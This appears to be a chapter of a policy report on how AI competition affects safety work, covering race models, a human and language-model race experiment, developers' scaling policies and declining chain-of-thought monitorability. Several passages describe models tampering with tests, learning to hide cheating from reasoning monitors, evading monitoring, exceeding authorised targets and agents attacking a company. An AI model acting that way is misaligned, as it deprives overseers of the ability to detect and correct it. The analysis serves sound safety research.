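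Information about whether a developer is keeping to an agreement is hard to separate completely from information about how advanced it is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms detect a breach by watching each other's capabilities, so they cannot check conduct without also learning who is ahead. Even if an evaluator reported only whether a developer had kept to the agreed pace, a rival that knew the developer's starting point could work out much about its current capabilities. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. Developers could object for a similar reason if checking their restraint exposed their research.

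### The limits of the two models

Both models have only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping under perfect visibility extends to more firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. But trust is harder to sustain with more firms. If a developer thinks each of four rivals has an independent 90% chance of being rational, it should put the chance that all four are rational at only 66%. The danger can persist even if only one firm is determined to race.

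Firms in the models also agree on the size of the danger. If they disagreed, a developer that kept going because it thought the danger was small would look to its rival just like a firm that never stops. Better evidence about the danger might then help more than better monitoring.

Another assumption is that safety progresses at the same speed whether firms race or pace themselves. *Racing to Ruin* includes no safety research, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* the threshold rises by itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, in line with Gan's model of three developers, that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. The fixed threshold captures part of this, since racing firms get further ahead of it. But it leaves out the possibility that racing also slows safety research, for example by diverting researchers and computing power, and the incentive,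 described earlier, to let a rival pay for that research.

The model also assumes a fixed lag. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy. A race could therefore lengthen the lag and make it harder for firms to return to pacing.

The limit on how far firms go in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on a stop being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could resume, threats to do so might support an earlier stop or sustain a longer race. They also consider a danger that persists after everyone stops. A high but constant hazard would then give firms no reason to stop, because stopping would not make them safer. Only the prospect that further development would add to the danger could restrain them.

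Finally, rivals have to be able to recognise each other's restraint. Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real developers have no agreed way to locate it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Two developers could each believe that they were pacing and that the other had gone too far. Reliable interpretability tools might both speed up safety progress and make restraint easier to recognise, by helping developers agree on what they had made safe.

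### Is interpretability as visible as a halt?

A halt in training leaves physical evidence. Gan describes a proposed pause between the United States and China in which both sides declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, however, that development inside commercial clouds is extraordinarily difficult to monitor, because outsiders cannot easily tell what the machines are doing. Checking a halt would therefore require access to data centres and their records.

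Using an interpretability tool leaves much less evidence. A probe uses so little computation that a rival watching a developer's data centres would not notice if the developer switched it off. Tracing circuits takes skilled researchers, but an outsider who saw them at work could not tell whether their findings affected a release. A developer could also run an audit as promised, find a serious flaw and release the model anyway.

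To confirm that a developer had adopted a tool, a rival would need to know that the developer used the tool on the released model, that the tool could have found the relevant problem, and that a bad result would have changed the release decision. Counting chips would show none of this, and system cards rarely show whether a bad result would have changed the decision. An embedded evaluator who attended the release decision could learn more, but seeing one release go ahead after good results would not show what the developer would have done after bad ones.

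Some uses of interpretability have effects that are easier to see from outside. If a probe makes a product refuse dangerous requests, a rival can buy access and test the product. The rival could notice within days if the refusals stopped, but it could not tell whether a probe, a separate classifier or the model's own training had produced them.

A developer gains little by secretly dropping a probe that takes little time or compute, so rivals hardly need to monitor its use. Dropping a six-week audit could save six weeks on every release, and rivals might not find out until a model failed in public, if at all. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lag before rivals notice would be very long for the kind of measure that competitors are most tempted to abandon. They might therefore manage to restrain their speed but still be unable to rely on each other's audits.

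## Evidence that competition reduces safety work

Formal models show how competition could reduce safety, but not whether it does. Researchers have tested this by having people, and later language models, compete in a simplified race. Developers' policies and release practices provide evidence from real competition, but their causes are harder to identify.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so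 it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

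The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, calculated from these rules, if both players chose one action and never changed it.

| Player's choice | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

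At 10%, Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the choice becomes an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival's action. If players can change their action, someone facing a rival who always plays Unsafe at 90% can play Safe once and Unsafe from then on. They lose the race by half a step, avoid the setback and earn 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points instead of 6.8.

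Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe moves after the first round was 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The share was 64.0% in the 10% condition, which the researchers added after seeing the early results. People therefore responded somewhat to the size of the risk, but their choices barely differed between 60% and 90%.

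The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the predictions had failed. A rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next one. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move was 0.607, which means that a player who had just played Safe had 1.83 times the odds (*e*^0.607) of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

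When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead in the race multiplied their odds of playing Unsafe by 0.74 (a coefficient of −0.296), and each step behind multiplied them by 1.34. Falling one step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%.

The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect's p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first move. Its direction also depends on the players' last moves. If a player has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same regression implies that each step of lead raises the odds of playing Unsafe again by about 19%. One reason may be that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so a lead partly measures how often a player has already played Unsafe.

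The effect of the rival's move is more consistent, but its size is uncertain. The coefficient fell to 0.282 in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. A coefficient of that size multiplies the odds of Unsafe play by 1.33 (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

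The experiment offers some evidence that people match a rival's risky behaviour, as players in an assurance game would. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how much safer people would have been without one. It also put only the players' own earnings at risk, whereas an AI accident could harm many others. It is unclear whether executives with billions of dollars and a board to answer to would behave like people playing for £2.

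### Language models in the same game

In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

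Groups with similar averages could still behave differently. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each group's choices and measured how much its predictions relied on each piece of information. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of this reliance for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was closest to people's. For GPT-5-nano, race position mattered most, at 44%.

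These results are poor evidence about competition between companies. In a separate test of whether a model could follow the game, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The researchers did not report the same full test for the seven models. The results also depended heavily on wording. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play in races with three to five models. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

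### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains the clearest statement from a developer that competition affects its safety commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

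Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

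This is good evidence that expected competition weakened a promise. It does not show that competition had already forced Anthropic to drop a safeguard, because Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also says in its announcement that it introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost. The company was worried about more demanding safeguards for future models.

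Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of some requirements. It cited a RAND report that called protecting a model against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible", a problem that restraint by rivals would not solve by itself.

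The pledge Anthropic removed may also have been less firm than it appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise it. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. By this account, many people had still understood the pledge as binding.

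Later versions allow more caution but do not restore the pledge. According to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes, version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover, but rivals cannot tell from either statement when it would actually pause.

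The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability for models that could automate AI research, while long delays depend on what other developers do. This fits the earlier analysis, in which a measure's effect on the release date matters more than its price. But the detailed goals behind these plans are public targets, not hard commitments.

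### Clauses that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 replaces the general pause pledge with commitments that depend on the competition. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic initially defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
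| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that it could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments resemble results from the formal models. A developer with a large lead can be careful without falling behind, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, and one with careful rivals matches their care, as in an assurance game. The commitments do not require a delay when the race is close and even one relevant rival is careless, which is when the models predict the most pressure to cut safety. Anthropic also has to match its rivals' care only if it has strong evidence of that care, so it may have no obligation when those rivals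 are secretive.

The policy also allows "marginal risk analysis", the argument that releasing a model adds less danger because similar models from other companies already exist. In the terms used earlier, competitors' models lower *H*, the harm that a measure prevents. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead when the overall risk from systems like its own is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

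OpenAI had already adopted a clause of this kind in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

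Both companies made part of their safety policy conditional on what rivals do. The clauses are evidence of how the companies expect to respond to competition, but they don't reduce safety work unless a company uses them. Even an unused clause could affect rivals, because those who read it learn that their own carelessness may lead others to relax safeguards. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could allow all the others to lower their requirements.

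### Testing time, late documents and ratings

Evidence about what developers did is less direct. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months before. Its sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both could be true, and the number of days alone cannot show whether the testing got worse. Finding out would require comparing how many serious faults testers find in a few days with how many they would find in several months.

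Anthropic's record is similarly ambiguous. In October 2024, the company extended the maximum time between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In a log from that month, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. A longer interval leaves more time for unnoticed progress, but it could also have produced better tests.

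Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its documentation. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month. Companies in a hurry would plausibly delay documentation, but a late model card does not show that the tests were late or skipped.

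The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published the same month by academic researchers, gave companies an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed both the questions and the set of companies, so the lower average does not show that any particular company became less open.

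The differences between companies are more informative than the averages. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index and xAI scored 14. Developers competing for the same customers and staff also received quite different safety grades. Companies' priorities, legal obligations and business models must matter too, since we would expect companies in similar positions to behave more alike if competition alone determined how much safety work they did. Neither the index nor the grades establish whether a company uses interpretability in its decisions, because both depend heavily on what companies disclose.

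### Safety work that survived competition

Developers have also adopted costly measures while competing hard. In May 2025, Anthropic alone introduced safeguards that included classifiers, which were expensive to run until the company found a cheaper design. It also gave up some possible sales of Mythos 5 by limiting the unrestricted version to vetted partners.

Some measures spread between competitors. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The timing is consistent with that account, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and its rivals may have been responding to governments or to the same risks. Competitors can also copy a framework much more easily than a six-week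 delay.

Interpretability has also spread to release documents, including the Claude system cards described earlier. If competition were pushing out all work without an obvious commercial return, we would expect developers to have cut this kind of analysis early. The growth of this analysis suggests that developers will adopt interpretability when it can answer a useful question without delaying a release, but we can't infer from this growth whether they would delay a release because of the answer.

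### Three explanations for low uptake

Developers may make little use of interpretability because of competition, immature tools or the low priority they give safety. The adoption condition given earlier, *B* + *sH* > *C* + *L*, helps distinguish these explanations. Competition raises *L*, the expected loss of position. An immature tool brings a small private benefit, *B*, and prevents little harm, *H*. A company that gives safety low priority may neglect even a measure that meets the condition, because nobody has the authority, staff or incentive to carry it out.

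Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into candidate features, are an example of an immature tool. In the 2025 paper *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes trained directly on the activations did better, especially on kinds of requests that had not appeared in training. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

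Competition is a poor explanation for that decision, because the autoencoders were less accurate than the probes as well as more expensive. The team was also still interested in looking inside models, as Google DeepMind went on to develop its probes for Gemini. However, results on one task cannot show that sparse autoencoders are useless, since they may still reveal properties that nobody had thought to build a probe for.

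Some evidence also suggests that developers give safety work low priority internally. Anthropic's policy describes its published safety goals as a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and fund. The work requires several parts of the company to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and it can conflict with immediate commercial aims. Anthropic also says its earlier policy spurred it to develop stronger safeguards. If a developer that emphasises safety needs public targets to keep such work moving, others probably have the same difficulty. Part of this difficulty is ordinary organisational friction, which would exist even without competitors.

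The explanations can also reinforce one another. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models could help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Fast development thus weakened the evidence, which made it harder to argue for slowing down. Similarly, a company under pressure to release products may move researchers away from interpretability, which would leave the tools immature for longer.

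### How to tell them apart

The three explanations predict different patterns of use:

| Explanation | What developers leave unused | When use should increase |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Tools that work but delay a release or weaken the model | When close rivals fall behind or accept the same delay |
| Immature tools | Tools that perform badly in tests, even when there is plenty of time | When the tools improve, even if competition stays intense |
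| Weak internal priorities | Even cheap tools that work and cause no delay | When leadership, budgets or staff incentives change |

The evidence fits a mixture of causes. Anthropic's commitments on delay explicitly depend on its rivals, which suggests that competition matters. The sparse autoencoder results suggest that immature tools also limit adoption, as does the fact that developers used probes once they were accurate and needed little compute. Weak priorities are the hardest cause to detect from outside, because a company that neglects a tool can say the tool was not ready.

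To separate the explanations, researchers would first need a tool with a known success rate. Suppose blind tests showed that a six-week interpretability audit found most of the flaws researchers had planted in a model, including many that cheaper tests missed. Developers could then no longer reasonably skip the audit on the grounds that the method was immature. Researchers could record whether each developer ran the audit, whether the findings changed the release, and how far behind the nearest rival was. If a developer ran the audit with a six-month lead but skipped it with a six-week lead, it would be responding to competition. If it skipped the audit whatever its lead, either its priorities would be at fault or it would place too little value on preventing the harm to justify the audit.

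Even this comparison could mislead, since a developer with a long lead may also have more money and better staff. A better test would be a rival's unexpected delay for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a power failure at a data centre. The delay would reduce the pressure on the developer without changing its tools, leadership or budget. If the developer used the extra weeks to finish an audit it had planned to skip, competition was probably the reason for the original plan. If it still skipped the audit and released the model on the original date, lack of time was probably not the reason.

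## Readable model reasoning under competitive pressure

A readable chain of thought helps separate these explanations. Developers already use it to catch misbehaviour and got it with little extra work, so immature tools cannot explain its loss. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Some commentators blamed competition, but the evidence for that is mixed.

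### A safety property nobody planned

Developers built reasoning models to get better answers, since models solve harder problems when they can write down intermediate results. These notes happen to be readable because models first learn to write by predicting human text. Korbak and colleagues argue that models therefore use their notes much as people use language.

A model's chain of thought may also contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat. This is because reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer.

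Researchers distinguish two reasons why a model reasons in writing. The task may need more steps than the model can manage internally, or the model may write out its reasoning from habit. Monitoring is more dependable in the first case, because a model that writes only from habit can stop without becoming less capable.

### How training and architecture can weaken it

The frankness can disappear if a developer starts to grade the reasoning. Suppose a model has to repair a program and earns 1 point if the program passes its tests. An honest repair succeeds 40% of the time, while tampering with the tests succeeds 90% of the time. The developer then subtracts 0.6 points whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. With these invented numbers, the expected rewards are:

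| What the model does | Reward for the answer only | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training without the penalty favours cheating but doesn't favour hiding it, so the developer can find the problem by reading the model's reasoning and then fix the tests. Adding the penalty gives the highest reward to cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention.

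Korbak and colleagues warn that less direct pressure may have a similar effect. The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers people like can change its reasoning too. A developer that penalises long reasoning to save computation may teach the model to leave out steps a monitor needs. Much larger-scale reinforcement learning could also make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because it rewards only the result.

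Changing a model's architecture can reduce how much reasoning it needs to write down. Information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model writes each token. If each layer can do one step of a task, and each step depends on the one before, a 10,000-step task takes at least 100 passes through a 100-layer model, or 50 through a 200-layer model. For a 150-step task, the 100-layer model would have to write down intermediate work, but the 200-layer model could answer immediately. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but extra depth reduces the necessary writing for the same reason. A model that could keep passing its internal numbers back to itself might not need to write any of its reasoning.

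### From a joint warning to a conditional norm

Korbak and colleagues published their warning in July 2025. They worked for rival developers and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and use them in training and deployment decisions. They also asked developers to explain in the system card any decision to deploy a less readable architecture. They did not recommend showing users the chain of thought, because embarrassing passages could lead developers to train the reasoning to look respectable.

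Later that year, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argued in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that an architecture that does not reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable architectures, but each might abandon them for fear of being outcompeted. The remedy would depend on how the monitorability tax, the extra cost of keeping models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. They also urged outside researchers to develop ways of monitoring the newer architectures, in case efforts to preserve the existing ones failed.

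In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, turned much of this into recommended norms. Its issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, advises developers to publish evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also advises them, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to look nice and, until interpretability offers similar insight, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps.

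The norm applies only with "all else equal," so a developer can adopt a less readable design that is cheaper or more capable without clearly breaking the norm. The Forum gives the example of turning down a slight capability gain that would make reasoning much less legible, but it sets no threshold and acknowledges that other considerations may override its recommendations.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

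OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the system card. A second model acted as a monitor and answered questions about Astra's work, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor recognises multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Shares of 80% and 90% would give 0.72, while a monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

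Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when the monitor saw both the reasoning and the actions. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which contained less of the relevant evidence. Much of the gap disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, but some remained on certain tasks.

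Astra could also do far more without any written reasoning. OpenAI mentions tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

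OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaved better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison is hard to interpret if the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, since a less monitorable model could receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. A test of the models' actions avoids this problem. In its launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that when faced with a difficult or impossible task without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

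At the launch event, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment beyond a certain level, according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. He added, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." The system card makes a similar promise, with an exception if OpenAI finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Neither statement gives the level at which OpenAI would stop.

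Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of information. OpenAI measured the decline and published it, as the paper recommended, but we cannot tell from the system card what results would have stopped the release.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) had offered an explanation for the decline. It claimed that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the claim was based on an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in numbers that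 people cannot read.

Running a model through the same layers more than once is commercially attractive. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model that runs through its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, cites studies in which such models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. He adds that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on it.

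Pachocki and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm. Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. However, Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the architecture as of October. OpenAI itself found that monitorability had declined, but the connection to recurrent depth remains uncertain.

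Outside researchers reacted strongly, though mostly with the caveat that the report had to be true. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. The Forum's norm is looser than a red line. It favours architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, and a model with limited recurrence could still need such reasoning.

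Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

### Google, Anthropic and the appeals from former staff

According to Davies and Bearman, Google also described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but still found its chain of thought "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". After Google adjusted for length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

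Anthropic's results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more control over its chain of thought than Mythos Preview under the most effective prompt. But Anthropic's audits suggested that its more powerful models were becoming less likely to give reasoning that misrepresented how they reached an answer. The companies used different tests, so their results do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

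Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on these problems. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the lead authors of the 2025 paper. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI and other developers not to do anything that would further reduce monitorability while they relied on it for safety. They quoted Pachocki's statement that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures".

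Balesni had been coordinating work between companies on limits to such architectures. The three deny leaking the story to The Information and say the leak undermined this work. They believe they acted within the scope of their jobs, while OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. Understanding AI reports both accounts without deciding between them. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders, and any agreement between companies would require such conversations.

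The two sides largely agreed on the goal. A research leader at OpenAI replied that he fully agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to Blick's *Licenciés par OpenAI, ils dénoncent les risques de l'IA*, which cites an internal memo seen by the news agency AFP. He also denied that OpenAI dismissed people for raising concerns. Yet OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests, as OpenAI acknowledged in the system card. Perhaps the decline in monitorability had not reached OpenAI's limit, or the company had found other evidence that satisfied it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI has not published the limit.

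### Does the case fit a multipolar trap?

Olson argues in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that something like a multipolar trap has begun, because OpenAI chose a commercial edge and set off an arms race. This is her interpretation of events, and some parts have more support than others.

Astra was clearly more capable than its predecessor. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, calls it "a meaningful step change". But Astra was also trained differently, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without recurrence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recurrence. Recurrence could also save money. The hypothetical developer described earlier, with running costs of $1 billion a year, would give up as much as $500 million by rejecting a design that halved the computation,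 whereas a probe would cost it $10 million. OpenAI's own saving may be much smaller, especially if it limited the recurrence.

There is little evidence that rivals have followed. No other leading developer has confirmed using recurrent depth, though this does not prove much, since companies rarely describe their architectures in detail. Google reported on Argon within about six weeks of Astra's release, too soon for it to have designed the model in response. The declines at Google and OpenAI look more like parallel developments than imitation.

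Developers seem to value monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving it a "core goal" of the company's research and says the company accepts a "significant compute cost" to monitor all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes the alignment team's significant investment in reading chains of thought, although the team is also preparing to lose them. Spending money on monitoring is better evidence than a public statement. Still, OpenAI's decision to release Astra suggests that the company valued the model more than the monitorability it had lost.

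The argument for a trap is weakest in its claim that no developer could have held back alone. In the fish farm example, a farmer's filter does almost nothing for his own income, but a developer that keeps its model readable can catch its own agents misbehaving, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI knows how useful this is, because investigators relied heavily on chains of thought to reconstruct how its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI used recurrent depth in Astra, it was not matching any known deployment by a rival, though it could have feared that one was coming. Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling also implies that OpenAI believes it could stop alone, at least for a while.

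An assurance game fits these facts somewhat better than a trap that nobody can escape. Davies and Bearman suggest that most leading developers consider monitorability important but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will do the same. The press report could therefore do damage even if Astra's recurrence was slight. A rival that thought OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning would have less reason to preserve its own, and an unpublished limit does little to reassure that rival.

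### More capable models may need to write less

The decline may have happened without any developer choosing to sacrifice readability. A person who is good at arithmetic can multiply two numbers without paper, and a more capable model may likewise solve problems in its activations that an earlier model had to work out in writing. Korbak and colleagues predicted in 2025 that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more of it internally.

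Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. Reuse adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, so a developer would get the same effect by building a larger model. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The decline Google reported for Argon fits this explanation, since nobody has reported that Argon uses recurrent depth.

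OpenAI's findings partly support this. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning and was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. But the company's statement about architecture covers only control, so recurrence could still have made the chains shorter.

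The size of the change is harder to explain by general capability alone. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. At that ratio, if Fable 5.1 solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. A gap that wide between two leading models suggests that something particular to Astra's architecture or training contributed. According to Understanding AI, greater ability and looping probably both played a part.

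If capability is the main cause of declining monitorability, a ban on recurrent depth would achieve little. Developers would lose readable reasoning by building better models, and could keep monitoring those models only by slowing down or learning to read their activations. Competition would still matter because it affects how fast developers build better models, but monitorability could fall even if they all followed the same norms. If recurrence is the main cause, a limit on depth could preserve much of the monitorability, and each additional loop increases the danger. Adding loops is also easier than building a larger model, since the extra passes reuse the same layers.

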